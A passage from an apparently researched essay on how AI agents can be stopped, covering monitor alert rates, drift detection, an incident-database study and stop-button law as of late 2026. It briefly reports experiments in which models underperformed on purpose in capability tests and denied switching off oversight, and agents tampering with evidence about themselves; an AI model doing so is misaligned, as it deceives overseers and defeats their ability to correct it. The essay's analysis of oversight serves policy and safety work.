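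Giving the authority to a human supervisor has its own weaknesses. Perez cites research showing that people defer to automated systems that are wrong, override ones that are right, and lose concentration when a process rarely needs them. An overnight migration is such a process. Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that they make algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a check that people can't perform. A supervisor who has a stop button but no realistic chance of using it well can also end up taking the blame. Perez therefore allows the machine to halt itself without a human decision and then call someone. Some aircraft flight-control systems can similarly take control away from the crew.

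A separate legal question is whether the owner of a website or service may shut out somebody else's agent. Perez expects these disputes to start from older cases about automated data collection. In one of them, LinkedIn blocked the company hiQ from copying its pages. hiQ won a preliminary order against the block, and an appeals court upheld that order twice. LinkedIn prevailed after more than five years, but on the basis of its user agreement and a settlement, so the case didn't establish a general right to exclude.

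### The evidence for a stop, and for starting again

Whoever has the authority to stop an agent must often decide whether to use it based on a monitor's alert. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 runs, of which 10 are doing something harmful. If it catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 109 alerts, of which 9 are genuine. A rule that required proof of harm before a stop would let most of the 9 continue while staff investigated. OpenAI's 30-minute rule instead requires teams to show that it is safe to continue. That is sensible when a pause does little harm, as with a research job that has good checkpoints. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

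Agents may also cause harm by drifting, which Perez describes as taking a series of small, reasonable-looking steps that ends in a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor for this and, by Perez's account, it detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If each step took ten seconds, that would give 37 seconds of warning, barely more than Control Room's lag, so a person would have no time to review the alert before stopping the agent.

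The agent can also affect the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. Experimenters have induced models to perform badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, and to deny having switched off oversight. Perez concludes that regulators and independent evaluators need their own access to the records used in that decision. An operator can apply the same principle on a smaller scale by keeping the logs where the agent can't write to them.

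Rules for resuming are rarer than rules for stopping, although the technical checks needed before resuming are well understood. OpenAI has begun to describe a standard for its own training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A stopped job could in principle resume once its safety case accounts for what went wrong, but the developer who writes the case also wants the run to continue.

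### When the stop itself does harm

IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. This objection is strongest when many organisations share the model, because an order to shut it down stops both the misbehaving agent and every other agent built on it, including some that may be halfway through payments, database changes or work that affects patients. The June directive affected more users than it covered because Anthropic had no way to separate the two groups.

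The threshold for stopping an agent is set the same way as the threshold for obeying a possibly forged stop request. If a wrong stop would do nine times as much harm as failing to make a needed one, the person deciding should stop the agent only if more than 90% confident that the stop is needed, rather than the 10% that applies when the harms are reversed. Because these harms vary, a single threshold for every kind of AI system would be wrong for most of them.

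This is a good argument for stops that affect fewer people, but it doesn't show that operators can do without a stop. A developer that can cut off one job, customer or type of request doesn't have to choose between halting everyone and halting no one. Perez also wants critical services to keep fallbacks that don't depend on AI, such as staff who can do the work by hand, so that they can survive a halt. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security doubts that an off switch for all AI is feasible, and compares it to shutting down the internet. He recommends that organisations control their own agents and block other people's.

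### What the incident record shows

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and applied the rules to the other 1,400. The AI system was central to the harm in 1,213 of these, and in about 80% of those cases nothing stopped the system.

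Two language models did the coding, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each read every incident without seeing the other's answers and answered three questions:

- Was the AI system central to the harm, or incidental to it?
- What stopped it? The options were an automatic technical cutoff, a decision by a private organisation, a cutoff by a platform or cloud provider, a court order, a government order, or nothing.
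- Could anyone have stopped it, and if no means of stopping existed, was the missing element technical or legal?

Perez then resolved the disagreements with a fixed procedure and judged the hard cases personally. This is a reasonable way to read 1,400 reports, and it shows where the judgments are shaky, as the rates of agreement before any disagreements were resolved make clear:

| Question | Models agreed | Cohen's kappa |
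|---|---|---|
| Was the AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped it? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | 60% | 0.32 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. On the question of what stopped the system, the two figures imply that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance, because "nothing" was so often the answer. Perez notes that kappa can understate agreement in such cases. Agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is right, because two models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake.

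Perez's most interesting finding, which rests on the least reliable question, is that where a stop would have been possible but didn't exist, the missing element depended on the kind of system. For deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, it was mostly legal, because someone could have intervened but nobody clearly had the authority. For physical harms and autonomous systems, it was mostly technical. Financial Express, reporting on an earlier version, said the missing element was legal in four out of five cases. The October version shows that this doesn't hold for the systems most like agents.

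The data need care in other ways:

- The 80% counts incidents in which no stop took place, including some where a stop was available. Financial Express describes it as the share with no usable stop, which is a stronger claim.
- The database contains only publicly reported harms and near misses. An operator who halts an agent before anything goes wrong usually creates no report, so the data can't show how often stops work.
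- Few of the incidents involved agents. Perez's definition of an agentic system also includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, whose stopping problems differ from those of a language model working in a codebase.
- A company that withdraws a product counts as having stopped it, even though that is very different from halting a run in progress.
- Perez registered the hypotheses and procedure publicly before resolving the disagreements, but after both models had finished coding and after reviewing a preview of 200 incidents. Perez states that the preview influenced the rules for resolving disagreements and not the findings.

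The 80% figure is decent evidence that AI systems that cause publicly reported harm usually keep running without interruption, but it is very weak evidence of how often an operator's attempt to halt an agent fails.

### The law in December 2026

Perez also surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements and company frameworks, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully sets out how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

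The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rule. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. Perez observes that the supplier must build this ability, but that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. Another article sets a loose threshold by requiring organisations using such a system to suspend it when they have "reason to consider" that it presents a risk.

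The rule doesn't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so an agent that migrates a company's codebase would usually fall outside the category even then.

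The United States has no equivalent federal law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". Congress had enacted no regime for stopping AI, according to Perez's October version, and both bills will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI doesn't specify who may order a halt. The October guide from three federal standards and security agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, is only advice and gives nobody that power either.

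California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on September 18 that calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for frontier models. It also calls for continuing independent verification that they work, which would mean something like regular drills by outsiders. Newsom's office named four advisers on September 23: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The order doesn't itself require any company to install a switch. In 2024, the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", but Newsom vetoed it.

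Older laws can still force a halt in particular cases. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models trained on pictures it had collected without proper consent. The agency had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, because outsiders can't easily confirm that no copy of a model survives. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, platforms must remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, even without a court order. Even this short legal deadline is far too long to stop an agent that is emptying an account.

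Perez proposes to close the gap by requiring that a working stop be maintained at each point where an agent can be halted, letting public authorities order agents cut off from infrastructure such as cloud services in an emergency, and giving regulators and independent evaluators access to evidence. The cutoff power is most useful when an agent's owner can't or won't act, because a few cloud providers can reach many agents at once. That reach also means a mistaken cutoff order would do the most damage, so this power especially needs limits on who may use it and a quick way to challenge it.
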